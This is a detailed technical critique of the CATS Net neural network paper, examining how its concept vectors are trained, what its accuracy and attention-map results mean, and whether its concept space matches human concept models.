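### How images shape the vector

News coverage of CATS Net has often reversed the direction of the mechanism. In *新型神经网络让AI实现类人概念形成、理解与交流*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, 陆 (2026) says that the CA module compresses visual input into a concept vector, which then steers the TS module. 刘 (2026) describes the process the same way in *模拟人类概念生成 科研团队提出新型神经网络框架*, a report from the news agency Xinhua. If this were right, every photograph would produce its own vector, and CATS Net would pass its visual evidence through a bottleneck, as a concept bottleneck model does.

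The 20-number vector is the CA module's input, and no part of CATS Net takes a photograph and outputs such a vector. Readers could mistake the vector for the module's output, because the abstract by Guo and colleagues describes the CA module as one that "extracts low-dimensional conceptual representations".

Images do influence the vector, but only during training and by way of the error. After each answer, backpropagation works out how the error would change if each gate were slightly different. For the first layer of gates, the rule is

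∂L/∂g₁ₖ = x₀ₖ · ∂L/∂z₀ₖ

where L is the error and k picks out one feature. The effect of a gate is proportional to the strength of its feature in the image at hand. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a fur feature of 3 and a metal feature of 0.5, the network has received the cat vector, and raising either gated signal by one unit would reduce the error by 0.2. Opening the fur gate by one unit would then reduce the error by 0.6, and opening the metal gate by one unit would reduce it by only 0.1. The calculation continues back through the CA module to the 20 numbers, which move mainly in directions that open the fur gate.

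One photograph moves the vector only slightly. Over hundreds of photographs, the effects of accidental features, such as a red sofa or a window, tend to cancel out, while features that most cats share keep moving the vector in the same direction. The compression described in news reports does take place, but it happens during training and produces one vector per category. Showing the trained network an unfamiliar animal doesn't create a new vector. Someone would first have to collect photographs of the animal, label them as one category, and search for a vector with the same backward calculation, as Chen and colleagues did for SEA-net's missing category.

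### Training on pairs

Guo and colleagues started each category's vector at a random point in the 20-dimensional space. According to a figure caption, the vectors may also all start at the same point. This only works if the vectors are trainable, because fixed, identical vectors would not indicate which category to test for.

Each training example pairs a photograph with a concept vector. In half of the pairs, the vector belongs to the photograph's category and the correct answer is Yes. In the rest, it belongs to a randomly chosen wrong category and the correct answer is No. Each category has about 1,280 photographs, so in a full pass each vector appears with roughly 640 photographs of its own category and 640 from the other 999 categories. A particular mismatch, such as the lifeboat vector with a seashore, therefore occurs less than once per pass on average, so the network is rarely trained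 on the hardest distinctions.

Guo and colleagues alternated between updating the weights and updating the vectors. They added the same random noise to the vectors as in SEA-net and switched it off for testing. In 20 dimensions, the noise moves a vector by about 0.26 on average. Two categories with vectors much closer together than this would often be hard for the CA module to distinguish, so training with noise favors vectors that are farther apart.

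CATS Net's training stopped after five epochs, when accuracy had levelled off, whereas SEA-net needed 2,000. If each phase counts as one epoch, the weights had three passes through the data and the vectors had two. The gap with SEA-net is smaller when measured in examples, at about 6 million pairs for CATS Net and 100 million for SEA-net. CATS Net probably also trained faster because ResNet50 had already learned to separate these categories.

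Guo and colleagues also trained the weights and vectors together, a comparison missing for SEA-net, and found accuracy comparable to that of the alternating schedule. They still call the alternating schedule optimal in the main text, but in the methods they justify it on the grounds that separate phases make concept learning easier to interpret. They compared only accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether alternation produces better organised vectors or weights that are easier to reuse for a new category.

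### What the accuracy figures mean

Guo and colleagues trained 30 networks from different random starting points. On photographs that the networks hadn't seen, Yes/No accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across the 1,000 categories. This is higher than SEA-net's accuracy, but it doesn't show that CATS Net has the better design, because SEA-net worked with 32-by-32-pixel photographs and CATS Net had an extractor already trained on the categories being tested.

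As with SEA-net, the accuracy is less impressive when most of the right answers are No. Suppose the network is right 95% of the time on both matching and mismatched pairs. ImageNet has 50,000 validation photographs, 50 of which show lifeboats. Given the lifeboat vector, the network would on average answer Yes correctly for 47 or 48 photographs and wrongly for about 2,500, so only about 2% of its Yes answers would be right.

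Guo and colleagues explain how they chose mismatched pairs for training, but not for testing. The chance level of 0.5 implies a roughly equal mix of matching and mismatched pairs. On such a mix, an accuracy of 0.95 could come from quite different patterns of error:

| Accuracy on matching pairs | Accuracy on mismatched pairs | Share of Yes answers that are right when 1 photograph in 1,000 matches |
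|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| 0.91 | 0.99 | 8.3% |

If the network never output Yes for a mismatch and missed one match in ten, its accuracy would again be 0.95, and every Yes would be correct. Separate figures for matches and mismatches would therefore be much more informative than the average.

The choice of mismatches matters just as much. ImageNet-1k contains about 120 breeds of dog. If Guo and colleagues drew the wrong category at random, only about 12% of the photographs wrongly paired with the beagle vector would show another breed of dog. A network that output Yes for every dog and No for everything else would get all the beagles and 88% of the mismatches right, for an accuracy of 0.94, even if it couldn't distinguish a beagle from a poodle. So a high score is good evidence that a vector picks out roughly the right kind of thing, but poor evidence that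 it picks out the exact category.

A tougher test would run all 1,000 vectors on each photograph and check whether the correct one gets the highest Yes score. Guo and colleagues don't report this test. A natural baseline would be ResNet50's original output layer, which ranks the correct category first about 76% of the time with the weights they used.

### Attention maps

Guo and colleagues also looked at which parts of a photograph affect the answer. They used a version of Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map over an image to show where the evidence for a class comes from. Just before ResNet50 reduces an image to 2,048 features, it has 2,048 small grids, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position. A feature's final value is the average over its grid. For a given concept vector, the method assigns each grid Aᵏ an importance

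αₖ = g₁ₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

where y is the Yes score before conversion to a probability, i and j mark the position in the grid, and Z is the number of positions. The method then adds up the grids in proportion to their importance, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

Guo and colleagues show that changing the concept vector changes which area of the same image is highlighted. Their examples include lifeboat, seashore and tench (a freshwater fish). Someone could use such a map to discover that a network recognises boats by the water around them, which they couldn't tell from the boat vector alone.

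However, the formula seems to count the gates twice. Each gate multiplies its feature before the feature affects the Yes score, so the gradient ∂y/∂A already contains the gate. Multiplying by g₁ₖ again squares it. Other things being equal, a gate of 0.9 would count nine times as much as a gate of 0.3, when its real influence is three times as large, so concepts would look more selective on the map than they are. With negative gates, some evidence against the category would appear as evidence for it. The formula would be correct if Guo and colleagues took the gradient with respect to the signal after gating, but they don't write it that way.

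The maps are also only illustrations. Guo and colleagues don't measure how often the highlighted area coincides with the object, or compare the maps with those of the original ResNet50, which can also produce different maps for different categories. A map that highlights the lifeboat shows where the evidence is, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to the boat's shape, its colour or the letters on its side.

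### Does the task need meaningful vectors?

To find out how much the learned vectors contribute, Guo and colleagues replaced them with fixed ones and trained only the weights. They also varied the number of layers in the two modules. The results for each variant are averages over five networks. The two figures marked "about" follow from the differences that Guo and colleagues report:

| Concept vectors | Layers in each module | Yes/No accuracy |
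|---|---|---|
| Learned, 20 numbers | 3 | about 0.963 |
| Fixed random, 20 numbers | 3 | 0.944 |
| Fixed word vectors, 20 numbers | 3 | about 0.935 |
| Learned, 20 numbers | 1 | 0.954 |
| Fixed random, 20 numbers | 1 | 0.793 |

With three layers, the network hardly needs meaningful vectors. Random vectors, which have no relation to the categories, lower accuracy by only about 0.02. This makes sense because ten binary digits are enough to give 1,000 categories different codes, and 20 real numbers can carry far more information than that. As long as the codes differ, a large enough CA module can learn which gates go with each one.

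Making the vectors trainable reduces errors by about a third in the three-layer network (from 5.6% to 3.7%) and by more than three quarters in the one-layer network (from 20.7% to 4.6%). The structure of the smaller network suggests why. With a single layer, the difference between the Yes and No scores is

score = Σₖ wₖ gₖ(**c**) xₖ + b

The weights wₖ and the constant b are the same for every category, so only the gates can make the classifier specific to lifeboats. Each gate is a simple function of the 20 numbers, so categories with nearby vectors get nearly the same gates. If the tench vector happens to be next to the lifeboat vector, the network has to use similar classifiers for a fish and a boat. Trainable vectors can move, so tench ends up near categories that need similar gates. A deeper CA module can distort the space enough to separate badly placed neighbours, which is probably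 why random vectors do so much better with three layers.

These results give a reason to expect meaningful geometry but don't establish it. High accuracy can't establish it, because networks with meaningless vectors achieve 0.944. The comparison also suggests that the pressure toward an orderly space is strongest when the modules are small. For their main experiments, Guo and colleagues used the three-layer design, where this pressure is weaker. They could have tested this idea by comparing the learned vectors of the one-layer and three-layer networks with human concepts.

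Word vectors place related categories close together, an arrangement that is meaningful to people, but the classifier did slightly worse with them than with random vectors. One likely reason is that the vectors for two breeds of dog may be so similar that the noise added in training makes them hard to tell apart, while random vectors are usually well spread out. Chen and colleagues multiplied the word vectors by ten before using them in SEA-net, a step that Guo and colleagues don't mention. Names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet-1k has two categories called "crane", the bird and the machine, and a word vector for the name alone can't separate them.

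Another comparison used one-hot vectors, lists of 1,000 numbers with a 1 in the category's own position and zeros elsewhere. These put every category at the same distance from every other and let the CA module learn a separate set of first-layer gates for each. Learned vectors of 100 numbers did better by a small margin, 0.0043, with a p-value of 0.0079. That is the lowest p-value a two-sided test of this kind can give, because there are 252 ways to split ten networks into two groups of five, and 2/252 is 0.0079. Each of the five networks with learned vectors must therefore have done better than each of the five with one-hot vectors.

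The noise may explain part of that difference. If Guo and colleagues added it to all 1,000 positions, the noise vector's length would average about 1.8, compared with 1 for the one-hot vector. Guo and colleagues also point out more basic drawbacks of one-hot vectors: they can't express any similarity between categories, and each new category requires another dimension.

Guo and colleagues conclude that trainable vectors and trainable modules are equally critical, but their experiments don't show that the two matter equally. Freezing the vectors lowered performance by about 0.02 in the standard design, and they report no network with trainable vectors and frozen random modules for comparison. They also tried vectors of 10 and 100 numbers and chose 20 as the best trade-off between compression and capacity. The 20 dimensions are therefore a design choice, and there is no reason to expect exactly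 20 natural properties behind the 1,000 categories.

### Labels and the claim of concept formation

Guo and colleagues present CATS Net as a model of how people form concepts from experience. They contrast it with multimodal language models, which in their view rely on symbols that language already provides. Their experiments used a fixed collection of photographs with no sound, and the network had no environment to interact with. Some news reports nevertheless describe it more broadly. According to Xinhua's *Chinese Researchers Create Neural Network for Modeling Human Concept Formation* (2026), CATS Net forms concepts "from raw sensory data like sight and sound" and generates new ones autonomously. 陆 adds that it does so by interacting with its environment.

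A more serious objection is that people had already drawn the boundaries of all 1,000 categories. Their labels determine which vector goes with which photograph and whether the right answer is Yes or No. The labels also shaped the feature extractor, a ResNet50 pretrained on the same 1,000 categories. The vision transformer that Guo and colleagues tried as an alternative had learned from those labels too.

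CATS Net doesn't use the words in its category labels, so renaming the lifeboat category "417" wouldn't change training. But the labels still specify which photographs belong together. If someone put lifeboats and teapots into one category, training would search for a vector for that category as well. CATS Net learns how to represent a given category in 20 numbers and how that category relates to others. This is part of forming a concept, but it doesn't include working out which things to group together.

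Three of the five people who developed CATS Net had already acknowledged the problem in 2023. In their paper on SEA-net, Chen and colleagues concede that humans had defined the categories. They argue that the method would readily extend to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. They say such an agent could form concepts and symbols without external guidance.

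This reply is partly plausible. An agent that gathers mushrooms could get its Yes/No signal from whether it falls ill, without anyone labelling a photograph "edible". Its body and the world would then determine the boundary between edible and poisonous, as they do for animals. But this signal would replace only the Yes/No answers. During training, CATS Net also needs to know which vector to use and update with each photograph, and the labels currently provide this. Without labels, an agent would have to decide for itself whether to reuse yesterday's vector for today's mushroom or create a new one. Neither the SEA-net paper nor the CATS Net paper reports an experiment of this kind.

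Other networks can perform the missing step in simple cases. The "what" system of Shan and colleagues infers the current stage of a task from the data, and the linear network with fast gates uses its errors to infer which of a few tasks it has been given. Both rely on each stage or task lasting for a while before the next one begins. ImageNet's photographs have no such order in time, although an agent moving through the world would often see the same object for several seconds.

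Chen and colleagues also propose a less demanding definition of understanding, under which a network understands a symbol if the symbol can configure it to perform the task the symbol refers to, such as recognising apples. Given its accuracy, CATS Net meets this definition at least roughly, but so do the networks with fixed random vectors, which formed no concept vectors of their own. The definition covers only how a vector is used, so meeting it isn't evidence that the vector has captured anything about apples.

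Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that CATS Net mostly handles concrete things that can appear in a photograph. Abstract concepts such as justice and freedom have no definite physical referent and vary a lot from person to person. This variation makes human annotations less reliable, which would be a particular problem for a method that gets its category boundaries from labels. People who disagree about whether a scene shows justice would give the network conflicting labels for the same vector, and training would produce a compromise that might match nobody's concept.

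## Whether the geometry and axes of CATS Net's concept space can be read

CATS Net's accuracy is poor evidence that its concept vectors mean anything, because networks with fixed random vectors do almost as well. Guo and colleagues therefore examined the concept space directly. Two of their tests look at how the network behaves at chosen points in the space, and two compare the space with models of human concepts.

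### One number at a time

To see what each axis does, Guo and colleagues gave a trained network 20 unit vectors, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros everywhere else. They ran the network with each vector on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and counted the Yes answers in five broad groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The groups were mammals, other animals, "instrumentality" (WordNet's term for things like tools, vehicles and furniture), other artefacts, and everything else.

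The unit vectors' responses were uniform before training but favoured particular groups afterwards. This would be expected if the axes had broad meanings, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one network, picked at random from the 30, and Guo and colleagues don't quantify the selectivity. Raw counts can also mislead when groups differ in size. If a vector produced a Yes for a random tenth of all photographs, a group of 350 categories would get about 1,750 Yes answers and a group of 50 about 250.

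A unit vector is also an odd way to find out what an axis means. The first layer of the CA module multiplies the concept vector by a matrix of weights, so the seventh unit vector picks out the seventh column. The test therefore shows what that column does without the other 19, which also contribute to the gates for apple or bus. Because the later steps are nonlinear, a column that raises the Yes scores for mammals on its own may have a different effect when combined with the others. It would be more useful to raise the seventh number by the same amount in all 1,000 trained vectors and record which Yes scores go up. If they went up mainly for photographs of mammals, whatever the starting vector, "mammal" would be a reasonable label.

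The test also lacks a control, such as 20 vectors of the same length pointing in random directions between the axes. If those were just as selective, the selectivity would be a property of the whole space rather than of the axes in particular. The next test by Guo and colleagues suggests that this is likely.

### Functional entropy

For any point in the concept space, Guo and colleagues measured how widely the Yes answers spread over the 1,000 categories. If cᵢ is the number of Yes answers in category i, the functional entropy is

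e = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

Suppose a vector's Yes answers fall evenly over all 1,000 categories. Each pᵢ is 0.001, and with natural logarithms the entropy is log 1,000, or 6.91, the highest possible value. If the Yes answers fall evenly over only ten categories, the entropy is log 10, or 2.30. Raising the constant 2.718 to the power of the entropy turns it back into an effective number of categories, here 1,000 and 10. (Guo and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, which only changes the unit.)

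A thousand random points sampled from CATS Net's trained concept space had markedly lower entropies than a random baseline. So even a point that belongs to no category tends to produce a classifier that responds more to some categories than to others. Unit vectors are also points in this space, so they should be selective whether or not the axes mean anything.

A vector can have low entropy without representing a concept that a person would recognise. Ten breeds of dog give the same entropy, 2.30, as ten unrelated things. The measure also ignores the number of Yes answers, so a vector that produces a single Yes in 50,000 photographs has an entropy of zero and looks perfectly specific.

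Entropy can also be high for a good vector. The lifeboat vector from the earlier accuracy example, with about 47 correct Yes answers and 2,500 wrong ones, would have an entropy of 6.87, almost the maximum, if the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other categories. Low entropy therefore shows that a vector's wrong Yes answers are few or concentrated in a few categories.

The baseline makes the result less impressive. The main text calls it random, and a figure caption describes it as sampling from the parameter space of the TS module, which seems to mean classifiers with random weights. Such classifiers are untrained, so they would have low entropy only if they happened to be very selective. Even one that gave Yes answers equally often for half of the categories and never for the rest would have an entropy of 6.21. The comparison shows that training made the network selective, but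 not that the arrangement of the concept vectors contributed much. A better baseline would be random points in the space of a network trained with frozen random vectors. If those points had equally low entropies, the trained weights would be responsible for the selectivity.

### Distances compared with human concepts

Guo and colleagues used the RSA method described earlier to compare the geometry of CATS Net's concept space with two models of human concepts. SPOSE49 describes objects by 49 dimensions derived from people's judgments of similarity, and Binder65 uses 65 dimensions grounded in neurobiology. They compared 332 concepts that appear in both ImageNet and THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object, and measured the distance between two concepts as one minus the correlation between their vectors.

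Guo and colleagues compared each human model with the average of all 30 networks' distance tables, and also with each network separately. The percentages in the table, which are not from their paper, estimate how often the two systems would agree on which of two pairs is farther apart, using the method in the first section.

| Human model | Average of 30 networks | Single network, on average |
|---|---|---|
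| SPOSE49 | ρ = 0.29 (60%) | ρ = 0.06 to 0.07 (52%) |
| Binder65 | ρ = 0.14 (55%) | ρ = 0.03 to 0.04 (51%) |

All four results are statistically significant. Guo and colleagues also report effect sizes for the single networks, 4.72 for SPOSE49 and 3.39 for Binder65, where researchers usually call 0.8 large. They calculate these by dividing the average score by its spread across the 30 networks, so a large value means that nearly every network scores above zero, even if only slightly.

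Averaging raises the score because each network's table contains something all the networks share and something peculiar to that network. The peculiar parts tend to cancel out in the average. If a typical network correlates with the human table at ρ₁, and the tables of two networks correlate with each other at r̄ on average, then the average of n tables should correlate with the human table at roughly

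ρₙ ≈ ρ₁ √(n / (1 + (n − 1) r̄))

Averaging the tables of 30 networks would change nothing if they were all the same (r̄ = 1), and would multiply the score by nearly √30, or 5.5, if they were almost uncorrelated. For SPOSE49, the score rose from about 0.065 to 0.29, a factor of about 4.5, which implies an r̄ of about 0.02. By this estimate, two CATS Nets trained on the same photographs hardly agree on which concepts are close together.

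One possible reason is that the vectors stayed close to their starting values. Each network begins with its own random vectors, training is short, and a three-layer network works well even if the vectors stay random. A single network's table might then mostly reflect the random distances it started with. Guo and colleagues could check this by correlating each network's distances before and after training.

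The single-network score is the relevant one for interpreting a particular network, since no network uses the average table. Measurement noise can't explain the low score, because a network's concept vectors are known exactly, unlike brain recordings, and the score of 0.29 shows that SPOSE49 is reliable enough for a much better match.

The average instead indicates what networks of this kind tend to learn. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks of varied design and found that some of them recur across networks. To study what such shared dimensions contain, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarities between images in 162 vision models into 50 dimensions per model and paid participants to label a representative sample of them. Of the dimensions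 that recurred least across models, 78% fitted neither a meaning nor a visual property, compared with 4% of those that recurred most.

So averaging probably keeps the part of a concept space that people find easiest to interpret. The rest still matters, because Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between how widely a dimension recurs across models and how much it contributes to its own model's similarities. Anyone interpreting a single network therefore has to deal with both widely shared and less common dimensions.

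*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared human similarity judgments with VGG-16, an ordinary classifier that had also learned the ImageNet categories, and found a correlation of 0.55. The study used more objects, a different kind of correlation and similarity tables rebuilt from fitted dimensions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for CATS Net. Still, the gap raises the possibility that CATS Net's image features already match human judgments better than its concept vectors do. In that case, learning the vectors would have lost some of the human-like structure in the features. Averaging ResNet50's 2,048 features over each of the 332 concepts and comparing those averages with SPOSE49 would test this. Guo and colleagues report a version of the Binder65 comparison that controls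 for these features, but they don't report one for SPOSE49.

### How Guo and colleagues estimated Binder65

The name Binder65 suggests a comparison with how people experience things. But Guo and colleagues didn't use people's ratings of the 332 objects. They estimated each value from word vectors, by correlating the vector of the object's name with the vector of the dimension's name. If a dimension is called "pain", the value for hammer depends on how similarly English texts use the words "hammer" and "pain". (Two of the original 334 shared concepts dropped out because this method could not represent them.)

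The score of 0.14 is therefore largely a comparison with language. It is still informative, since word use carries a lot of information about concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations in language models trained only to predict text capture human similarity judgments and align with brain activity. But the score can't confirm that CATS Net's space reflects the neurobiological properties that the 65 dimensions are named after.

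The indirect method matters more for Guo and colleagues' suggestion that CATS Net captures abstract dimensions even though it learned only from pictures. They split Binder65 into subdomains and found significant matches for spatial, temporal and emotional dimensions, among others. A simpler explanation is that words for animals and words for tools occur in different contexts, so their vectors differ on almost any set of dimensions, including the emotional ones. A network that separates animals from tools by appearance would then match every subdomain to some extent. The choice of objects makes this more likely because, according to the figure caption, the comparison used stimuli from a brain-imaging experiment, all of which are animals, small artefacts or large artefacts. Repeating the comparison with only the animals would show whether the emotional and temporal matches remain.

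### Best matches for named dimensions

A few axes could have clear meanings even if the geometry is hard to read. To check, Guo and colleagues correlated each SPOSE49 dimension, such as food, with each of the 20 numbers in a network's concept vectors across the shared concepts. They kept the highest of the 20 correlations for each network. They highlight four of the 49 dimensions, for which nearly all 30 networks had a highest correlation above 0.107, the usual significance threshold for a single correlation.

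That threshold is too easy to pass here, because the best of 20 attempts will look good even if none of the axes is related to food. With 332 concepts, the correlation between two unrelated lists varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√331, or 0.055. The highest of 20 independent values from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, so the expected best match is

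1.87 × 0.055 ≈ 0.10

Each unrelated axis has a 2.5% chance of exceeding +0.107, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. The last row of the table gives these chance values, and the third column is the square of the mean.

| SPOSE49 dimension | Mean best match | Variation explained | Networks above 0.107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal/tool | 0.274 | 7.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Furniture | 0.189 | 3.6% | 30 of 30 |
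| Long/thin | 0.177 | 3.1% | 29 of 30 |
| Food | 0.176 | 3.1% | 28 of 30 |
| Any, with 20 unrelated axes | about 0.10 | about 1% | about 12 of 30 |

Guo and colleagues don't specify whether they ignored the sign of the correlations. If they did, the chance values rise to about 0.12 and 19 of 30 networks. Both calculations are approximate, because most objects score near zero on a SPOSE dimension and a few high scorers can have a large influence. Even so, the observed matches are clearly better than chance, so the concept vectors in almost every network contain information about metal, food, furniture and shape.

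The matches are still too weak to serve as labels. The best one, metal/tool, leaves more than 92% of the variation in the axis unexplained, and these four are the examples that Guo and colleagues chose to highlight. Because there are 49 dimensions and only 20 axes, one axis can be the best match for several dimensions, so "metal/tool" and "long/thin" might both refer to the same axis. In their study of 162 models, Mahner and colleagues avoided this by matching dimensions one to one. They also shuffled the images to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, and corrected their scores for it.

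A deeper problem with using best matches as evidence about axes is that information spread across many axes can also produce them. If all 20 numbers together predict an object's metal/tool score with a correlation of R, the information lies in a random direction relative to the axes, and the axes are uncorrelated and vary equally, then the best single axis will correlate with metal/tool at about 0.42R on average. (Fitting 20 unrelated numbers to 332 concepts would give an R of about 0.25 through overfitting alone, which corresponds to the chance value of 0.10 for the best axis.) An R of 0.65 is therefore enough to produce the observed 0.274 in a space that contains a good deal of information about metal but has no axis that means "metal".

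The relevant comparison is with randomly rotated copies of the concept space, which keep its information and change only its axes. If the original axes had better matches than the rotated ones, they would be special in some way. This comparison would take little computing and no retraining.

### What the network's behaviour leaves open

The rotated copies would also work just as well in the network, provided that the first layer of the CA module changed to match. In fact the same is true of a much larger family of changes. Guo and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their equations. Leaving out constants, the first layer computes

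g₁ = W**c**

where **c** is the concept vector and W is a matrix of weights. Take any invertible 20-by-20 matrix M, meaning any linear change that can be undone. Replace every concept vector **c** by M**c**, and replace W by WM⁻¹. The first layer now computes

(WM⁻¹)(M**c**) = W**c** = g₁

The gates are unchanged. Everything after this point depends on the concept vector only through g₁, so the network's answer to each question about each photograph is also unchanged.

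M can be a rotation, but it can also stretch or skew the space, which changes the distances as well as the axes. In an invented two-dimensional space, apple is at (1, 0), pear at (1, 2) and bus at (4, 0), so apple is closer to pear (distance 2) than to bus (distance 3). One gate has weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so its values are 0.4 for apple, 1.0 for pear and 1.6 for bus.

Halving the first number of every vector and doubling its weight to 0.8 leaves the gate values at 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. But it moves apple to (0.5, 0), pear to (0.5, 2) and bus to (2, 0), so apple is now closer to bus (distance 1.5) than to pear (distance 2). A person reading the distances would draw opposite conclusions about two networks that behave identically.

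CATS Net's behavior therefore fixes neither its axes nor its distances. Some structure stays the same whatever M is. For example, three concepts on a straight line stay on a straight line, and any property that a weighted sum of the 20 numbers could predict remains equally predictable. M isn't random either, because training starts from particular vectors and adjusts them step by step, and the vectors of similar categories tend to move in similar directions. That is presumably why the distances match human judgments a little better than chance.

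A good RSA score therefore shows how training happened to arrange the vectors, and it could fall after a change that left the network's behaviour the same. A bad score doesn't show that the network treats concepts differently from people, because stretching could be hiding a fairly human-like organisation in each CATS Net. In that case, 0.065 would understate how human-like the organisation is.

### How much the noise constrains the space

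Guo and colleagues added noise to the vectors during training, which weakens this argument somewhat. They limited the noise to 0.1 per number, whatever the scale of the space. In the example with apple, pear and bus, noise of 0.1 in the halved first number affects the gate as much as noise of 0.2 did before the halving. The two versions of the network behave alike in testing, when there is no noise, but the version with the halved number would make more mistakes in training.

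So the noise discourages squeezing the concept space but not stretching it. Doubling the first number in every concept vector would make the noise matter less, and Guo and colleagues mention no penalty on long vectors. The noise sets something like a minimum distance between concepts that the network must tell apart. Beyond that minimum, it does little to determine whether apple is nearer to pear or to bus.

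The noise does even less to fix the axes. Its standard deviation is 0.058 in every direction. It fills a cube aligned with the axes, so it never exceeds 0.1 along an axis but can reach 0.45 towards a corner. However, each gate takes a weighted sum of the disturbances to all 20 numbers, and unless one weight dominates, that sum has much the same distribution however the space is rotated. Any preference for the original axes is therefore likely to be slight.

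A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing a measure that gives the same result before and after any such change:

| Measure | After a rotation | After stretching along the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one axis with a named property | Changes | Same |
| Straight-line distances between vectors | Same | Change |
| One minus the correlation between vectors, as in the RSA above | Can change | Can change |
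| Best linear prediction of human judgments from all 20 numbers | Same | Same |
| Yes scores on a shared set of photographs | Same | Same |

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses a measure close to the linear prediction in the fourth row. It fits the linear transformation of a network's representation that best predicts which of three objects people choose as the odd one out, then tests the transformed representation on images not used in the fitting. If someone applied this to CATS Net, the fitted transformation could undo any stretching M had introduced. Testing on new concepts would be essential, because a 20-by-20 transformation has 400 adjustable numbers and there are only 332 concepts. The published method also penalises large transformations to limit overfitting, so it is still slightly sensitive to stretching.

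The measure in the last row of the table involves no fitting. A researcher would run all 1,000 concept vectors on the same photographs and treat two concepts as close if they produce similar Yes scores. This describes the network's behaviour completely for those photographs, and M can't affect it. It would also allow a fair comparison with networks that have frozen random vectors. Those networks might be just as human-like by this measure, since photographs of apples and pears have similar features whatever the vectors are. The human-like organisation would then exist in CATS Net, but a person couldn't read it from the 20 numbers.

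### Axes designed to have names

SPOSE49 has readable axes because its designers built it to have them. The basic data are odd-one-out choices. A model of this kind gives each object a vector **w** and measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, written **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ. The probability that people will pair objects i and j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

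P(i and j) = exp(**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) / [exp(**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) + exp(**w**ᵢ · **w**ₖ) + exp(**w**ⱼ · **w**ₖ)]

The apple, bus and tin of beans from the first section are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) on the axes "edible" and "metal". The tin has a similarity of 1 to both the apple and the bus, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. The model predicts that people will pair the tin with the apple 42% of the time, the tin with the bus 42%, and the apple with the bus 16%. Stretching the space would change these predictions, so people's choices constrain the distances in a way that CATS Net's Yes/No task does not.

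Rotating the space would not change the predictions, but it can violate two further constraints. The values cannot be negative, and most of them should be zero. Rotating the example by 45 degrees puts the bus at (−0.71, 0.71), which the first constraint forbids. Mahner and colleagues (2025) explain that a sparse description is plausible because only a few properties characterise any real object. They also explain that dimensions without negative values can't cancel each other out, so each one adds some part to an object's description. People can then name a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

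CATS Net's vectors are not constrained to be non-negative or sparse. Gating allows both constraints, and training could penalise negative and nonzero values in the 20 numbers. The CA module could still compensate for a change of scale, but most rotations would increase the penalty. Guo and colleagues report no such version, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. Twenty dimensions may also be too few for sparse descriptions of 1,000 categories.

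Such dimensions can be extracted from an existing network afterwards. Mahner and colleagues applied the odd-one-out task to VGG-16. They ran the network on 24,102 images of 1,854 objects and used its internal activations to determine the odd one out in 20 million sets of three images. Fitting a sparse, non-negative model to these choices gave 70 dimensions, and the same procedure gave 68 for 4.7 million human judgments. Du and colleagues extracted dimensions of this type from multimodal language models, also in 2025.

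Many of VGG-16's dimensions were easy to name, such as food, technology, roundness or green things. The best correlated with a human dimension at 0.80, far above the 0.274 for metal/tool in CATS Net. But overall, raters found them less interpretable than the human dimensions, and more of them concerned appearance than meaning. The 70 dimensions summarise choices derived from a layer of 4,096 signals. Unlike CATS Net, VGG-16 has no input where someone could raise the value of a dimension such as "food".

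Mahner and colleagues then checked whether the labels were right, and three tests supported them. Heat maps highlighted relevant parts of the images, pictures generated to maximise a dimension matched its label, and changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly had the predicted effect. But when the researchers looked for images on which the network and people disagreed, they found that a dimension apparently about animals had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh.

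## Passing concepts between networks and from human word vectors

A concept vector from one CATS Net doesn't work in another, because each network has its own weights for turning the vector's 20 numbers into gates. The first network's apple vector would set more or less arbitrary gates in the second. Guo and colleagues therefore used a third network, a translator, to convert one network's vectors into the other's. If a translated vector lets the second network recognise a category it has never learned, the two concept spaces must have something in common. The experiment worked well enough for them to conclude that separately trained networks share "a common lexical-semantic structure".

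### How the hundredth category gets across

The experiment uses CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories that SEA-net also trained on. Guo and colleagues trained 100 pairs of networks. In each pair, the teacher learned all 100 categories and the student learned 99, with a different category missing each time. In one pair, for example, the student never learned apples.

The translator needs examples of matching vectors, but the two networks share only 99 categories. To get more examples, Guo and colleagues froze the teacher's weights and found 96 more vectors for each category. They reused the search that had taught SEA-net a missing category, starting from a new random point each time. Pear, for example, then has 97 teacher vectors, including the original.

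The search's repelling loss, which pushes a new vector away from existing ones, does little to spread these vectors out. A new vector identical to an old one adds only 0.001 to the total error, while guessing gives an error of about 0.69 per answer. If the random starting points have values between 0 and 1, two of them are typically about 1.8 apart, and at that distance the repelling loss is practically zero. The loss can keep vectors from nearly coinciding, but the variety among the 97 vectors must come mostly from the random starting points.

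The translator has ten hidden layers of 500 neurons. For each shared category, Guo and colleagues trained it to turn all 97 teacher vectors into the student's single vector, by minimising the squared difference between its output and that vector. They then passed the teacher's apple vector through the translator, gave its output to the student, and tested the student on photographs. The student's weights stayed the same throughout.

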